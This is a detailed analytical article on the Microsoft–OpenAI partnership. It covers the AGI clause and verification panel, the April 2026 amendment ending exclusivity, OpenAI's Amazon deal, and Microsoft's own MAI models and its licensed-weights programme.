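Besides research IP, AGI affects two kinds of exclusivity. The companies wrote that Microsoft "continues to have exclusive IP rights and Azure API exclusivity" until AGI. (An amendment in April 2026 made the licence non-exclusive, as the terms quoted by Willison show, so this part of the October agreement lasted about six months.)

Nadella said in an interview that OpenAI can run ChatGPT on any cloud but must run its API, which other companies use to build on its models, on Azure. In their February 2026 joint statement, OpenAI and Microsoft described this exclusivity as covering "stateless" APIs, where the server stores nothing between requests and each request contains everything the model needs. Even stateless calls resulting from OpenAI's new partnership with Amazon would run on Azure.

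OpenAI can now develop products jointly with other companies. If the product is an API, it has to run on Azure. Other products can run on any cloud. Dylan Patel asked Nadella about a case in which OpenAI and the software company Salesforce train a model together and deploy it on Amazon's cloud. Nadella answered that such a custom arrangement would have to run on Azure, with a few exceptions. One exception now allows OpenAI to offer US national security agencies API access on any cloud.

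OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verifies AGI. The October agreement spreads the payments over a longer period, so some could still be due after verification. Microsoft would keep its non-exclusive licence through 2032 and its shares in OpenAI.

The panel reviews whether AGI has been reached only after OpenAI declares that it has. The companies have published no way for Microsoft to start that review. OpenAI can therefore delay a declaration for as long as it likes, but it can no longer decide alone that it has reached AGI, which removes most of the threat in the old clause.

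### What OpenAI gained

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Zeus Kerravala, a technology analyst, told Nolan that cloud exclusivity was something Microsoft "was struggling to meet anyway". Nadella's account supports this. He said in November that he hadn't wanted Microsoft to become the host for one huge customer.

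OpenAI may also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they "meet requisite capability criteria". If OpenAI published the weights of its best model, Amazon and Google could offer it on their own clouds, and Microsoft's exclusive rights would be worth very little. The criteria therefore probably set a maximum capability, so that OpenAI can release weaker models but not its best ones. They could instead be a safety test, or include one. OpenAI had already published two open-weight models in August 2025, so either the earlier contract allowed some such releases or Microsoft consented to them.

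### Microsoft's rights in 2029, 2031 and 2033

The table shows how the October 2025 terms apply if the panel verifies AGI during 2028 and if it never does. The table assumes that "through 2030" and "through 2032" mean to the end of those years, and that internal models count entirely as research IP.

| Microsoft's right | 2029 (AGI in 2028) | 2031 (AGI in 2028) | 2033 (AGI in 2028) | 2029 (no AGI) | 2031 (no AGI) | 2033 (no AGI) |
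|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released models and products, including weights, architecture, inference code and fine-tuning code | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exclusivity of those rights | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exclusive hosting of OpenAI's API | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Confidential methods and internal models | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Data-centre hardware and software designs | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Unclear | No |
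| Consumer hardware | No | No | No | No | No | No |

It is unclear whether API exclusivity continues after 2030, because the companies tied its end only to AGI, while Microsoft's January 2025 summary had it running through 2030. Altman also seems to have given 2030 as the date in a joint interview with Nadella, but the transcript in Sharma's *Satya Nadella and Sam Altman Jointly Address Key Issues* reads as if it had been translated out of English and back, so it is weak evidence for the date.

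If AGI were verified in 2028, Microsoft would lose its exclusivity and two to three years of rights to research IP, but its main licence would run just as long. The loss could still hurt Microsoft, because it would come just after OpenAI had worked out how to build AGI, when Microsoft would most want to know the method.

Microsoft loses its research rights at the end of 2030 even if the panel never verifies AGI. For the next two years, it would still have OpenAI's released models but no right to learn how OpenAI made them.

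### What the companies left undefined

In February 2026 the companies wrote that "the contractual definition of AGI" had not changed since October, so the contract does define AGI, but they have not published the definition. It could be the charter's definition, the reported $100 billion in profits or something new. heise online wrote that the profit test no longer applies, but the companies haven't confirmed that. The definition would affect who should sit on the panel. Accountants could check a profit forecast, but judging whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work would require economists and AI researchers.

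The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* recalls that both chief executives had dismissed the term in 2025: in February, Nadella called claiming an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and in August, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". OpenAI had also written that March that it viewed the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is that gradual, no particular day stands out as the one on which a system became AGI, but the contract requires one because research rights and revenue sharing end on that day.

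Nobody outside the companies knows who will be on the panel, how it will reach a decision or how long it may take. OpenAI declined to give The Verge any details, Field reported. Brad Gerstner, the investor who conducted the joint interview, said that the companies would choose the members together and that the panel would decide fairly quickly. Neither chief executive corrected him in Sharma's transcript. Joint selection would be normal, since companies often appoint arbitrators that way. The Decoder objects that the process has no independent oversight and leaves the decision to the companies with the most at stake. That is only partly fair, because Microsoft and OpenAI want opposite answers and each would resist experts who favoured the other. But the objection holds if both would rather not put the question to the panel, because they could amend the contract or never convene the panel,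 and nobody else would have a say.

The "appropriate safety guardrails" on models after AGI could require Microsoft only to filter dangerous requests and guard the weights closely. But Microsoft might instead have to use the most powerful models through an API while OpenAI kept the weights. It would then be unable to run and alter those models itself, and its access would be closer to a customer's. The companies have not disclosed who decides what is appropriate. If OpenAI does, it has a new way to restrict Microsoft's access after AGI, on grounds of safety.

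Microsoft may now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it uses OpenAI's IP to do so before AGI is declared, its models are "subject to compute thresholds", which the companies described as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today". Field reads this as a limit on how much computing power Microsoft may use, which is almost certainly right, but the companies published neither the number nor the unit. "Size of systems" might refer to the number of chips or to the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A limit on chips would be much less restrictive, because a cluster half as large can do the same number of operations by running twice as long.

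Microsoft could soon reach even a high threshold. Scott Guthrie, who runs its cloud business, said in a November 2025 interview that the company tries to increase its training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months. He said that Fairwater 2, its new data centre in Atlanta, would provide about ten times the capacity used to train GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model. If the threshold were ten times the capacity of GPT-5's system, Fairwater 2 alone would reach it. If it were a hundred times, Microsoft would need another tenfold increase, which it would achieve in 2027 if it kept up that pace.

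The threshold applies only to models that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's IP, so it matters what counts as using that IP. Copying weights or code clearly does. It is less clear whether an engineer who has read OpenAI's training notes and then joins Microsoft's own AGI project brings OpenAI's IP along. Software companies sometimes avoid this problem by keeping people who have seen a rival's code off the team that writes a competing program. Doing the same would hamper Microsoft's project, because the people who know OpenAI's methods best are probably among those it most wants to include. The threshold also applies only until AGI is "declared", whereas research rights end when the panel "verifies" it. Read literally, this wording would let OpenAI lift the threshold by declaring AGI, even if the panel then rejected the declaration.

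The last gap is what Microsoft must do with its copies of the models when its rights expire. It could easily delete the original weights in January 2033, but Nadella plans to spend seven years fine-tuning and further training OpenAI's models on Microsoft's data. By then, the altered versions could be running inside Excel, Copilot and thousands of customers' applications, and they would contain a great deal of OpenAI's work and some of Microsoft's. The companies have not said whether Microsoft could keep running them, or whether it would also have to stop using models distilled from OpenAI's. When Dylan Patel asked how Microsoft would stay among the leading labs after losing access to OpenAI's models, Nadella talked about the team he was hiring and did not suggest that Microsoft could still use any of the old models.

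The problem arises two years earlier for research IP. When Microsoft's right to confidential methods ends, that could mean only that OpenAI stops sharing new ones, or that Microsoft must also stop using those it has already learned. In the first case, Microsoft could keep using a training method that OpenAI disclosed in 2029. In the second, Microsoft would have to identify every project that used the method and replace it, and OpenAI would have to trust that Microsoft had done so.

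## The April 2026 amendment

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their October agreement after six months. By then, OpenAI had given Amazon, Microsoft's biggest rival in cloud computing, a role in selling OpenAI's technology that seemed to conflict with Microsoft's exclusive rights.

### OpenAI's deal with Amazon

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in the company. Amazon would pay $15 billion at the start, and the other $35 billion depended on conditions that the companies did not name. OpenAI promised to spend $100 billion over eight years with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on top of an existing $38 billion contract. By the end of July, Amazon had invested the full amount and held roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

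AWS became the only outside cloud company with the right to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks). OpenAI and Amazon also agreed to build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for agents, which AWS customers would use through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models.

Microsoft still had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's "stateless" API. By contrast, the environment on Bedrock would store the context of earlier steps itself, so an agent could keep track of its progress through a long task, as *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* explains.

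Stateless APIs and stateful environments are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose an agent handling a refund reads the customer's email, looks up the order, checks the returns policy and writes a reply, consulting the model at each step. With a stateless API, the developer's program keeps a record of the earlier steps and sends it with every call. In a stateful environment, software on Amazon's cloud keeps the record. Either way, some program has to give the model the accumulated text before the model can answer. Microsoft could have argued that each of these exchanges was a stateless call that belonged on Azure. OpenAI could have answered that the customer was buying a complete environment, which Microsoft had no exclusive right to host.

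It was also unclear where the models would run. Azure was still to handle any stateless calls from the Amazon partnership, but OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) described a product that "runs natively in Amazon Bedrock". OpenAI also planned to use Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, to meet demand for the product, so at least some of OpenAI's models would probably run on Amazon's machines.

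In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering suing OpenAI and Amazon, according to CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share*. Microsoft took no legal action, according to Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026). Microsoft had a good reason to settle. By Foley's figures, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. OpenAI can pay for those orders only if it keeps raising money, and Amazon was offering it $50 billion.

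### What Amazon may do with the models

OpenAI and Amazon disclosed far less about model rights than about financial terms. They will develop customised models that Amazon's developers can use, alongside Amazon's Nova models, in "customer-facing applications". Amazon's teams "will be able to tailor OpenAI models" for products and agents that serve customers directly.

"Tailor" could mean fine-tuning through OpenAI's API, or it could mean that Amazon's engineers work on the weights themselves. The companies haven't disclosed which they mean, who owns a customised model, how long Amazon may use it or whether Amazon may distil it into Nova. Fine-tuning through an API seems more likely, because Microsoft's licence was still exclusive in February and OpenAI could hardly have given Amazon similar rights without breaching it.

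If OpenAI runs its models on Trainium chips that it rents from Amazon, Amazon's data centres hold copies of the weights. Amazon may therefore store models that it can use only within the limits of the customisation deal.

Amazon paid almost four times the $13 billion Microsoft had invested, for a stake about a fifth the size of Microsoft's. As far as the companies have disclosed, Amazon got no general licence to OpenAI's IP or right to its know-how. Much of the difference in price comes from the rise in OpenAI's value since Microsoft invested, but Microsoft's technology rights also look unusually generous compared with Amazon's.

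### The new terms

On April 27, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced the amendment. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's IP for models and products through 2032, but the licence is now non-exclusive. OpenAI may serve all its products to customers on any cloud, which ends Azure's exclusive hosting of the API. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a revenue share at the same percentage through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft also remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and a major shareholder.

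The announcement gives neither the percentage nor the cap. A news article, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, puts the percentage at 20.

Microsoft may have given up less exclusivity than the announcement suggests. Under the terms published in October, exclusivity ended only with AGI. But a day later, Nadella told investors on Microsoft's earnings call that the revenue share, the exclusive IP rights and the API exclusivity would continue "until AGI or through 2030". If he meant whichever came first, exclusivity would have ended by December 2030 even without the amendment, two years before the licence, so Microsoft lost at most four years and eight months of exclusivity.

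OpenAI can now give Google or Amazon a licence as broad as Microsoft's, although it has no obvious reason to do so. The more immediate change is in sales. Azure had been the only public cloud to offer OpenAI's most capable models natively, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, and this had drawn business customers to Azure. Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the day of the announcement.

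In return, Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI when it resells OpenAI's models. If Microsoft had also been paying 20%, for example, it would have paid OpenAI $20 of every $100 a customer spent, and it now keeps the whole $100. Unless the contract contains some other fee, Microsoft can build OpenAI's models into its products until the end of 2032 and pay only the cost of running them.

OpenAI must still release its products first on Azure, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Foley and The Next Web both paraphrase this with "or", which would let OpenAI launch on another cloud first if either condition held. With "and", OpenAI can do so only if Microsoft lacks a necessary capability and also declines to add it, so Microsoft can keep the launch by adding the capability.

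The companies haven't explained how this rule fits with Amazon's exclusive right to distribute Frontier. One possibility is that OpenAI runs Frontier on Azure and sells it directly, while AWS is the only cloud company allowed to resell it.

### Fixed dates instead of AGI

Under the October terms, OpenAI stood to gain at Microsoft's expense if the expert panel verified AGI sooner. If OpenAI's revenue were $100 billion a year and it owed Microsoft 20%, each year by which verification came earlier could have saved OpenAI up to $20 billion. Under the amendment, OpenAI owes the same percentage regardless of whether or when it builds AGI, so the revenue share no longer gives OpenAI a reason to declare AGI prematurely or Microsoft a reason to dispute such a declaration.

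Fixed dates create other incentives, mostly near the deadlines. OpenAI will owe Microsoft a share of its revenue for December 2030 but perhaps nothing for January 2031, so it may want to postpone some large sales by a few weeks. It will have a similar reason to hold back a strong new model late in 2032, until Microsoft's licence has ended. Microsoft will want OpenAI to release everything it can before then, and will want replacements ready. A well-drafted contract can limit such manoeuvres by defining when revenue counts and when a model falls under the licence, though it is much harder to draft around a dispute over whether a machine is generally intelligent.

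OpenAI's payments could also stop before 2030 because of the cap. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach a hypothetical cap of $50 billion after $250 billion in sales. If it got there in 2028, it would owe nothing for the next two years. Technical progress can therefore still end the payments early, but only by increasing OpenAI's sales. Once the payments ended, Microsoft would profit from OpenAI's growth mainly through its shares in OpenAI and the computing power OpenAI buys from Azure.

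The dates also change who benefits if AI improves quickly. Before the amendment, a breakthrough in 2027 could have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and its revenue share. Under the April terms, Microsoft would keep collecting its share, up to the cap, and could use the new models for five more years. Slow progress is now a bigger risk for Microsoft, because its licence could expire shortly before the most valuable models arrive.

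The AGI clause had already lost most of its original purpose in October, when OpenAI licensed models developed after AGI to Microsoft. The April amendment also removed the financial consequences of reaching AGI, apart from any that the companies have not announced.

### Terms missing from the announcement

The published text doesn't establish that the amendment removes the AGI clause entirely, although The Next Web wrote that it does and Foley also concluded that the "until AGI" condition was gone. The phrase about technology progress applies only to OpenAI's revenue payments, and AGI can no longer end Microsoft's exclusivity because that exclusivity has already ended. But the October agreement also used AGI to limit Microsoft's research rights and Microsoft's own AGI work, and the April announcement mentions neither limit.

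The table lists five October terms that the announcement leaves out. For each term, it shows what would follow if the companies kept the AGI trigger for that term, and what would follow if they dropped the trigger everywhere.

| October 2025 term | If the AGI trigger remains | If the companies dropped the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Rights to research IP until verified AGI or the end of 2030 | Microsoft could lose access to confidential methods before 2031 | The rights run to the end of 2030, unless the companies set new terms |
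| Expert panel to verify AGI | It still decides when research rights end early | It has no known purpose |
| No rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware | No effect | No effect |
| Compute thresholds for AGI work with OpenAI's IP | They apply until AGI is declared | They need a new end date or no longer apply |
| Safety guardrails on models after AGI | They apply to those models | They need a new starting point or no longer apply |

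Most of these terms probably survive, because an amendment normally leaves in force whatever it doesn't change. The hardware exclusion almost certainly survives, since it never depended on AGI and without it Microsoft could claim that its licence to "products" covers OpenAI's planned devices.

The case that the expert panel survived the amendment is weaker. The companies wrote that they wanted to simplify their partnership, and keeping a panel mainly to decide when Microsoft loses access to OpenAI's research methods would fit that aim poorly. They may also have given research IP a fixed end date. If they didn't, OpenAI would still gain from verified AGI, because it could stop sharing those methods before the end of 2030. The announcement doesn't settle whether the panel remains.

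### What Microsoft has told investors

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June 2026, describes the partnership in one short paragraph. Microsoft writes that it holds rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "including models and infrastructure", for use in its products. The paragraph gives no end date and doesn't mention research IP, the panel, consumer hardware, compute thresholds or guardrails.

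The April announcement covers only "models and products", but Microsoft's use of the word "infrastructure" suggests that it still has rights to OpenAI's data centre designs, possibly including its chips. The announcement also says the companies are "collaborating on next-generation silicon", which is consistent with this reading. But Microsoft used almost the same words about infrastructure in January 2025 and may have reused them, and two companies can work on a chip together without either licensing its designs to the other.

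Microsoft also warns its shareholders that a partnership may end in "early termination or renegotiation" if the contract does not provide for changes in circumstances. It gives OpenAI as an example of such a partnership, and by then the two companies had renegotiated twice in nine months. Elsewhere in the report, Microsoft states that its research and product development do not depend materially on any single licence. If that includes the OpenAI licence, the claim is hard to believe of Copilot, but it is probably standard wording that predates the partnership.

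Microsoft uses its licence to build on OpenAI's technology as well as to resell finished models. On its earnings call for the March 2026 quarter, Microsoft told investors that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to lower its costs. One example was Researcher, a Copilot tool that now adjusts how much reasoning it does based on the complexity of the request. Microsoft didn't say whether this work involved changing the weights.

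The financial figures are more detailed, but outsiders can't use them to work out how close OpenAI is to the cap. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June, including the revenue share. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from the quarterly filing that Microsoft recorded another $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of all its revenue. Neither total separates the revenue share from OpenAI's payments for computing power.

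As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have announced further changes to the licence. A prospectus from OpenAI could clear up much of what remains unknown. Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft to the SEC in June without deciding when to go public. No public version seems to have appeared. If OpenAI goes ahead with an offering, it will probably have to describe Microsoft's rights to investors and file the agreement itself, although, like Anthropic, it could ask to black out the most sensitive parts.

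## Microsoft's own models beside the licensed ones

Microsoft can build on OpenAI's models until the end of 2032. Since October 2025 it has also been free to compete with OpenAI in building AGI. In June 2026 it introduced a reasoning model trained without distilling anyone else's models. In November it announced it would license its own weights to customers.

### Limits before October 2025

Neither company has published the limits that applied to Microsoft before October 2025. The Decoder reported that Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI until 2030. The October announcement supports this, because it presents Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners as new. According to *Microsoft AI chief says company was “set free” from OpenAI* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said in a June 2026 interview that Microsoft was "set free" from OpenAI to pursue superintelligence,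 meaning AI well beyond human ability.

The old contract still allowed Microsoft to build language models. Microsoft AI announced a general-purpose model, MAI-1-preview, on August 28, 2025, two months before the new agreement (Laurent, 2026, *Microsoft MAI Models Explained*). The companies must therefore have distinguished ordinary models from AGI, possibly by computing power, as they did in October for AGI work that uses OpenAI's IP.

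OpenAI had reason to want such a limit, because it was giving Microsoft its know-how and letting Microsoft engineers work inside OpenAI. Without a restriction, it could have been training its strongest competitor.

In November 2025, Microsoft AI named "humanist superintelligence" as its long-term goal, meaning advanced systems that stay subordinate to human purposes, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *MAI (Microsoft)*. The people building its models now sign their announcements as the "Superintelligence team".

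### Earlier models with borrowed abilities

Microsoft's best-known models before MAI were the Phi family, which are small enough to run cheaply, in some cases on a laptop. Microsoft's researchers had a large model write explanations and exercises, then trained the small models on that text. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Phi models as distilled from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 models.

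OpenAI forbids ordinary customers to train competing models on its outputs. Microsoft trained its Phi models on such outputs for years and published the weights of many of them. Either its licence allowed this, or OpenAI consented, or both companies considered the models too small to compete with OpenAI's. Phi is probably the best public evidence that Microsoft is allowed to distil OpenAI's models, a question that Nadella avoided in his November 2025 interview. But permission to make a small model wouldn't necessarily extend to a large one.

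According to the same article, Microsoft also made a reasoning model, MAI-DS-R1, by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1, whose Chinese developer had published the weights.

### MAI-Thinking-1

Suleyman announced seven new models on June 2 in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026). The most important was MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1. Its technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), gives far more detail than most large companies now publish about their models.

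The model has about 1 trillion weights but uses only 35 billion of them for each token. Every second layer contains 512 small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them. Running the model therefore takes much less computing power than it would if every token used all the weights.

Microsoft AI first trained it on 30 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips. A further 3.55 trillion tokens, with a larger share of science and mathematics, prepared it for reasoning. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per active weight per token:

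6 × 35 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

This leaves out the last stage, reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI used it to train three specialist models, one each for scientific reasoning, programming, and helpfulness and safety, and then combined them. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* reports more than 8 million practice environments.

| Benchmark | What it tests | MAI-Thinking-1 |
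|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 52.8% |
| AIME 2025 | A school mathematics competition in the US | 97.0% |
| AIME 2026 | The following year's competition | 94.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Competitive programming problems | 87.7% |

Microsoft AI considers the model competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-tier model, on a wide range of benchmarks. So seven months after the October agreement, Microsoft could build a good mid-range reasoning model on its own, but it had not caught up with the leading labs.

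The other June models have narrower uses. MAI-Code-1-Flash writes code in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. Press reports citing Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1 Flash Model Card* put its size at 137 billion parameters (another word for weights). The rest generate images and speech or transcribe recordings.

### The models of November 2026

Microsoft released seven more models on November 17. In *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), Microsoft AI mostly compared them with rivals on price:

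| Microsoft model | Compared with | Performance | Price or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% of its coding quality | About 40% |
| MAI Code 2 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 5% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna | Equal | 65% |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Better on CyberGymE2E, a security benchmark | Under 2% per task |

If the two comparisons for MAI Code 2 use the same tests and prices, Opus 5.5 costs eight times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and performs only about 2% better. Much of MAI Code 2's price advantage over Opus would then come from Opus's high price. A small difference in the average score can also matter a lot to a customer if it comes from the hardest tasks.

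Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Flash* also reports that 64% of users preferred the web interfaces MAI Code 2 designed to those from GPT-6.1 Sol. Microsoft compared its coding model with OpenAI's Sol, but its security model with OpenAI's Astra. The headline figures for MAI Code 2 therefore don't show how far it is behind OpenAI's best model at programming.

Most of the announced gains are in specialised work. In November Microsoft AI still listed MAI-Thinking-1, then five months old, on its website as its model for complex reasoning. Microsoft still has to offer another company's model to customers who want the most capable general model available.

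### What "without distillation" rules out

Microsoft AI writes that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 "without distillation from third-party models". In the June announcement, Suleyman wrote "We don't distill from other labs", which clearly includes OpenAI, even if "third-party" might not because OpenAI is a partner and partly owned by Microsoft.

The statement rules out the method used to train Phi. Microsoft AI used no text written by language models in the first stage of training and excluded Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. MAI-Thinking-1 also began reinforcement learning without prior training on examples of reasoning. Developers often train first on a stronger model's worked solutions, which gives their own model useful approaches to improve on. MAI-Thinking-1 had to develop such approaches through trial and error.

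Some text from other companies' models almost certainly got into the training data anyway. Microsoft AI promises only "an effort to avoid and remove AI-generated content". Code made up 55% of the training tokens in the first stage, and Microsoft collected public code from GitHub up to June 2025. By then, programmers had been publishing code written with AI assistants for years, and one of the most popular assistants, GitHub Copilot, ran on OpenAI's models. Learning from scattered fragments is much less effective than deliberate distillation, but MAI-Thinking-1 probably learned a little from OpenAI's models.

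Bouchard points out in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?* that the claim is narrower than it sounds, because Microsoft used self-distillation and synthetic environments during reinforcement learning. In self-distillation, a model learns from the outputs of another version of itself. This doesn't contradict the claim, since the teacher model belongs to Microsoft, but a customer who read only the headlines could conclude that no AI-generated text was used at any stage.

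Microsoft also used other companies' published work. It split text into tokens with OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer and found near-identical documents with a small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It took the pattern of its own model's attention layers, which relate the words in a text to each other, from Google's Gemma 3. None of this is distillation, but Suleyman exaggerated when he wrote that Microsoft had built "every component of the system" itself.

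The promise also doesn't cover every model Microsoft makes. Its Decision-1.1 model, which makes quick choices inside other software, is built on Google's Gemma 4, as Dotson (2026) reports in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*.

### Staff and shared infrastructure

A more important gap concerns what Microsoft's engineers know, because Microsoft had a right to OpenAI's confidential methods while they were developing MAI-Thinking-1. In 2024 Suleyman reportedly complained that OpenAI was withholding documentation of how it trained o1, and 20 months later his division published a detailed recipe for training a reasoning model. An engineer who had read OpenAI's notes could have chosen better rewards, or avoided an experiment that had already failed at OpenAI, without copying any outputs.

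Nothing public shows that this happened. The report credits many of its design choices to published research, and by 2026 the basic methods for training reasoning models were widely known. A skilled team could have built the model without OpenAI's documents. But "without distillation" describes what the model learned from, so it would still be true if the team had followed OpenAI's methods closely.

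The difference could matter under the contract. If Microsoft used OpenAI's confidential methods, OpenAI might argue that MAI-Thinking-1 depends on research IP, and Microsoft's rights to that IP expire by the end of 2030. Microsoft would then want to show where each idea came from. A detailed report that cites many public papers would help, whether or not Microsoft wrote it for that purpose.

Infrastructure is harder to separate from Microsoft's work with OpenAI. Microsoft trained the model on its own Azure cluster with its own training software, but its skill at running 8,192 chips together must come partly from the years it spent building supercomputers with OpenAI.

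### Why Microsoft would give up a shortcut

Distilling OpenAI's strongest model would probably have produced a capable reasoning model sooner. Microsoft AI accepts that distillation is faster, but argues that a model trained this way lacks the "steerability and robustness" it needs to keep improving through prolonged reinforcement learning. The argument is plausible because a student model can imitate the form of a good solution without learning when to use it. To test it properly, Microsoft would have to train two otherwise similar models, one distilled and one not, and compare how much each improved under reinforcement learning.

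Microsoft also has a commercial reason. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Is Exploiting Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model* describes a sales pitch based on copyright uncertainty. A company that distils another lab's model can't fully check what that model was trained on, so it may inherit that lab's legal problems. The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat* presents the MAI models as a way to avoid settlements like Anthropic's, which cost more than $1 billion.

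Microsoft's own models are less safe than its claim of clean, appropriately licensed data suggests. ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft's First Reasoning Model Arrives with a Provenance Pitch* notes that the technical report describes data that is "publicly available and licensed", including a crawl of about 1.2 trillion web pages. A page can be public without its owner having licensed it for training. Microsoft AI respects websites' instructions to crawlers and excludes known piracy sites, but it doesn't disclose its full list of datasets, so customers can't check the data for themselves.

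The contract with OpenAI may be Microsoft's strongest reason to leave OpenAI outputs out of its training data. If Microsoft distilled its main model family from OpenAI's models, it could face a dispute over whether to switch that family off when its licence ends in 2032. It would also have trouble licensing the models to others, because customers would ask whether OpenAI had any claim on the weights. A model with no OpenAI outputs in its planned training data avoids most of these problems.

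It's also possible that Microsoft has no right to distil OpenAI's largest models and is presenting that restriction as a principle. Phi makes a complete ban on distillation unlikely, but Microsoft could still be barred from distilling into large models. Apple, which has less experience in building large models, has chosen to distil Google's Gemini.

### MAI Licensed Weights

In November 2026 Microsoft began licensing the weights of its own models through a programme called MAI Licensed Weights. According to Maldonado (2026), in *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure*, customers can adapt a model and run it in their own Azure environment, but Microsoft does not publish the weights. Customers may run the weights only in Azure, according to Dobler (2026), in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*.

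The programme extends Frontier Tuning, a service Microsoft introduced in June. As Microsoft describes it, the customer supplies material from its own business, and the system produces a tuned model along with skills and software for using it. Microsoft offers licensed weights at first only through what it calls Frontier Company engagements, which customers arrange with their account team, according to Microsoft AI's *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own*.

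That page gives several results from tuning:

- AT&T's version of MAI Code 2 Flash beat GPT-6.1 Sol at routine analysis of its 5G network and cost one-fiftieth as much.
- Optimizely, a software company, raised its model's score on a test of writing code for website experiments from 66.1 to 83.6. Each successful result cost about a fifteenth of what GPT-6.1 Sol charged.
- Woven by Toyota, which develops software for cars, tuned a model to correct violations of an industry coding standard. In 44% of the cases where other companies' models had produced fixes that needed human rework, the tuned model's fix was ready to use.

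These figures support Microsoft's claim that a small model can do well at one narrow job. But they seem to compare a tuned Microsoft model with rivals not tuned for the same work. Woven by Toyota's figure also covers only cases where the other models fell short, so it doesn't show how often the tuned model failed where they succeeded.

Microsoft gives its customers less than it received from OpenAI:

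| | OpenAI's licence to Microsoft | MAI Licensed Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the model | Fine-tuning and further training, according to Nadella | Tuning for the customer's own needs |
| Where the weights run | On Microsoft's machines | On Microsoft's machines, in the customer's Azure environment |
| Access to confidential methods | Until the end of 2030 at the latest | None announced |
| End date | 2032 | Not disclosed |
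| Altered models after the licence ends | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The rule about location lets Microsoft stop a customer's model, because Microsoft runs the data centre. OpenAI has no such control over Microsoft's copies of its models and would have to rely on Microsoft to delete them. The rule also makes leaving expensive, because a company that has spent a year tuning a model can't take it to Amazon's cloud and has to buy computing power from Microsoft for as long as it uses the model.

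Microsoft AI doesn't explain on that page who owns the tuned weights or whether a customer may distil them into a model it could run elsewhere. But Suleyman wrote in June that Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, will own the medical model it is developing with Microsoft. Mayo Clinic will first use the model in its own environment, and Microsoft will later offer it to other organisations through Azure. Mayo Clinic brings rare clinical data and expertise, so most customers probably can't expect the same terms.

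Microsoft has been less strict in other cases about where its models run. In June it announced that MAI models would also be available through Fireworks AI, Baseten and OpenRouter, which give developers access to many models (Thurrott, *Build 2026*, 2026). Developers can tune the weights there too. This doesn't necessarily mean Microsoft handed over the weight files, because a platform can pass requests and training jobs on to Azure.

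Microsoft has also signed an open letter supporting open-weight models, along with Meta, Nvidia and more than 20 other companies. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* argues that Microsoft benefits when customers choose among many models, because it can host them all. The terms of MAI Licensed Weights fit that explanation well, since Microsoft earns money from Azure whichever model the customer tunes.

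### How much Microsoft still needs OpenAI

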